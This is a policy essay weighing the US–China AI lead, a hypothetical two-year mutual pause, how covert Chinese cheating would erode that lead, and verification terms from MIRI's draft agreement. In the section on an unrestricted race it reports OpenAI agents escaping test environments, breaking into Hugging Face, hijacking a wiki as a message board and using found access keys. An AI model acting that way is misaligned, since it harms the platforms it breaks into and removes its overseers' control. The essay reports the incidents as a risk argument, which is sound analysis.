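### How far ahead is the United States?

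In spring 2026, McGuire estimated that the gap between American and Chinese models was eight months. The US government's testing centre got the same figure that spring, when it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The centre said the gap was widening, but The Decoder points out that independent measurements showed it staying roughly constant.

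On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four months to fourteen. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the American lead had probably narrowed. According to Business Today (2026), an April 2026 report from Stanford University called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model was ahead by just 2.7 percent. But a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

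In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of tests on building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *On Kimi K3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall and probably six. British and American government testers found it far behind the best models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late November the United States had tightened its export controls and American companies were trying to stop distillation, which could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

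A reasonable range is therefore four to nine months, with McGuire's figure near the top.

The American advantage in compute is much larger. McGuire's figure of 2 percent compares what China will produce in 2026 with the computing power of American firms. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. It will make a quarter as many chips, and its best chip has about a seventh of the performance. The two estimates are fairly consistent, since Nvidia is one of several American companies that design AI chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

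Production figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies use. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1, and the Astral Codex Ten article *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the world's AI compute that year and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1.

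National totals can also mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to give one company enough chips to keep up with the best American one, even if it doesn't match the United States as a whole. However, China's biggest sites are still small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

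### What does an eight-month gap mean?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading model could handle tasks about 4.7 times as long as a model eight months behind it. The best public models had reached about 27 hours, which would put the trailing model at about six.

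Eight months of progress looks smaller on Epoch AI's index. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight months adds about 9 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Neither conversion shows how much more powerful the leading country would be. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* emphasises as a weakness. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the acceleration may not extend to other work. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has units of equal size, unlike the scale on a thermometer. A model that handles tasks five times as long therefore isn't necessarily five times as useful to an army.

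The conversion also assumes that Chinese models follow the same path as American models, eight months behind, and Kimi K3's uneven results suggest that they don't. But it shows why the same gap in months matters more as progress speeds up, and *On Kimi K3* makes the same point.

### How much of the lead would be left?

Suppose the two countries agree to stop for two years at the level each has reached. The American lead is L months. China secretly continues at a fraction s of its normal pace, and the United States finds out after t months. The remaining lead is then

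L − st.

For instance, if L is 8, s is one half and t is 12, the remaining lead is 8 − 6, or two months. A negative number in the table means China is ahead.

| Lead at the start, and pace of the secret project | Found after 3 months | After 6 | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, quarter pace | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 months, half pace | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| 8 months, full pace | 5 | 2 | −4 | −16 |
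| 4 months, half pace | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | −8 |

The figures apply only if American companies could restart at once. If restarting took two months, and China spent those months racing openly with all its chips, the American lead would shrink by another two months. In the second row, a breach found after a year would then leave the United States with no lead.

A secret project would probably be slow at first. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a secret project with a quarter of a leading Chinese company's compute would work at half the company's speed, and one with a sixteenth would work at a quarter.

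The project would also get less help from America. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets by distilling American models, smuggling chips and spying. The current gap reflects both, so Washington can infer little from it about how fast China could catch up during a pause.

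On the other hand, progress might not be smooth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency by about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A secret team that made a similar discovery could close the gap very quickly. Its progress could also speed up as AI took over more of the research, or as the team gathered more chips, as in Gan's model.

The absolute level of China's AI matters as well as the size of America's lead. In a year of cheating at half pace, China would make six months of progress instead of the twelve it would make in an open race. Its best AI would be less advanced than in a race but closer to America's. That is an improvement if the main danger is that somebody loses control of a very powerful system, but a loss if the main danger is Chinese military superiority, which depends on the gap. If China cheated at full pace, it would advance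 as fast as in a race, and the agreement would slow only the United States.

The United States could also recover some ground. If China were four months ahead when the United States found out, and American research then ran 1.9 times as fast as China's, the United States would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in four or five months. This is optimistic, since Chinese companies have kept the gap fairly steady for years with far less compute, partly by copying. Parrack adds that even with equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China. But having more AI workers might not help if, before the United States caught up, China built a system that could disable American defences.

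The AI Futures Project is more confident that cheating would fail. In its scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A covert project would win only if it stayed hidden and moved fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at under 10 percent in that scenario. A reader objected that China would win anyway by slowing America down. But China would have to hold back most of its own AI industry to do that, so it would count as a win only if slowing America were China's main aim.

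### Which terms would limit the damage?

The most detailed proposal for a strict agreement is MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ calculations, about a five-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. This limit would have prohibited DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

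The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. At the training speed assumed earlier for H100s, 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A cheat would therefore have to hide a larger group of chips or split the work among many small sites. Inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored buildings, at least until monitoring built into the chips was reliable.

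The rule works only if governments find the chips that already exist. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 percent of them, according to *Introducing Plan A*, another Astral Codex Ten article. If China hid 1.5 percent of the estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents it has at home, it would have 27,000 hidden chips' worth of computing power. A training run as large as Grok 4's would take about a year and a half on those chips. The estimate looks optimistic because outsiders know little about smuggled chips, but it illustrates how a good initial count would slow down a cheater.

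Scher and colleagues would ban some research too, because better algorithms would otherwise erode the limit on training.

If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its work. Sanctions are slow, and a project moving at half pace would gain another month on the United States for every two months governments spent arguing. The United States could respond faster by restarting its own AI development immediately, but that would revive the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

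China could also withdraw openly instead of cheating. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that this could make breakout quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. But the United States has far more chips than China, so it would gain more from a quick restart. If China gave the four months' notice that Finke recommends and followed the rules until it left, the United States would have lost none of its lead to cheating.

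The draft would also phase in its rules, starting with openness and confidence-building and adding the strict limits later. The United States would lose little from a breach in the early stages, because American companies would still be working almost normally.

Even so, Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." An American who values that lead above all would object even if China complied perfectly. Scher and colleagues answer that racing is more dangerous.

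Many of these protections would need Beijing's cooperation, but the United States could keep several without it.

| Protection | Does it need China's consent? |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and monitored data centres in China | Yes |
| Limits on Chinese training and research | Yes, because Beijing has to enforce them |
| Satellites and spying | No |
| Controls on foreign chips and chipmaking tools | No, but allies have to help |
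| Better security for American models and algorithms | No |
| American chips and staff kept ready to resume work | No, unless the agreement restricts them |
| Sanctions, or an end to American restraint | No |

The protections that need China's consent mostly help the United States detect a breach early, while the others mostly slow China down or help the United States respond. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States would lose its best source of information, but the expulsion would be an obvious warning.

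### Would the alternatives be safer?

A broken agreement is worse than no agreement only if the United States would do better under some other policy. The table compares the main options using the same eight-month lead. The figures for a race and for use limits assume that the current gap does not change.

| Policy | American lead after a year | Does it slow dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | About 8 months | No |
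| Use limits alone | About 8 months | No |
| Tighter export controls with talks | Longer; McGuire hopes for 18 to 24 months eventually | Only if the talks later produce a limit |
| Denial without talks | Longer, if the controls work | In China, but not in America |
| Mutual stop, China complies | 8 months | Yes |
| Mutual stop, China cheats at half pace and gets away with it for a year | 2 months | Yes in America, partly in China |

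**An unrestricted race** would avoid any loss from Chinese cheating, since China would have promised nothing. But the United States could still lose its lead through theft. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as foreign spies can steal models and research secrets from American companies. Those companies aren't on track to defend themselves against a hostile state. If China stole a frontier model, it could close most of the gap in a day, much faster than any secret project in the table above could.

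Accidents are already slowing American companies down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and downloaded US Census data with access keys they had found online. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about such behaviour. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might slow the United States little or not at all overall.

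OpenAI's accidents show that the United States could count on a lead of less than eight months after a year of racing, though they don't show that it would lose nothing by halting for two years. A worse accident might also do more harm than a Chinese lead would. A system that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten Americans first, even if China were years behind.

**Use limits alone.** The United States would lose relatively little if China broke a use limit. These limits don't restrict development, so China couldn't exploit one to catch up. If China secretly broke a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, the United States might face a more automated Chinese military, but it would keep its lead and its best models. However, use limits do little about a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

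**Tighter controls with talks.** McGuire's "maximum pressure" controls would make a later agreement safer for the United States. If the United States had an 18-month lead, a year of undetected cheating at half pace would leave it 12 months ahead instead of two. The controls would also slow a secret project by making chips scarcer. McGuire blames loopholes for much of China's access to American technology, and the November rule on renting chips abroad addresses one of them.

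Anthropic also expects tighter controls to give the best chance of working with China on safety, though it competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the controls. Neither McGuire nor Anthropic shows that China would negotiate. The November rule angered Beijing and hasn't yet produced any sign of a limit on AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got an overwhelming advantage. China might negotiate, as McGuire hopes, or it might steal more, try sabotage or decide that the United States would never accept a fair deal.

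Controls may also make an eventual agreement harder to verify by pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei's harder-to-track chips. And while Washington waits for the lead to grow, American companies continue to build more dangerous systems. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling at the rate METR reports, in 18 months models would handle tasks 32 times as long as they can today.

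**Denial without talks.** Dodge and Hochberg would tighten the controls and refuse to negotiate. This avoids the risk that officials will bargain away too much, which worries R Street. If the controls worked, the United States would gain about as large a lead as under McGuire's plan. But it would have no agreed limit if AI became too dangerous, and without an incident channel China might mistake an American accident for an attack. Dodge and Hochberg also recommend going as fast as possible, which would leave less time to fix the faults that let OpenAI's agents escape.
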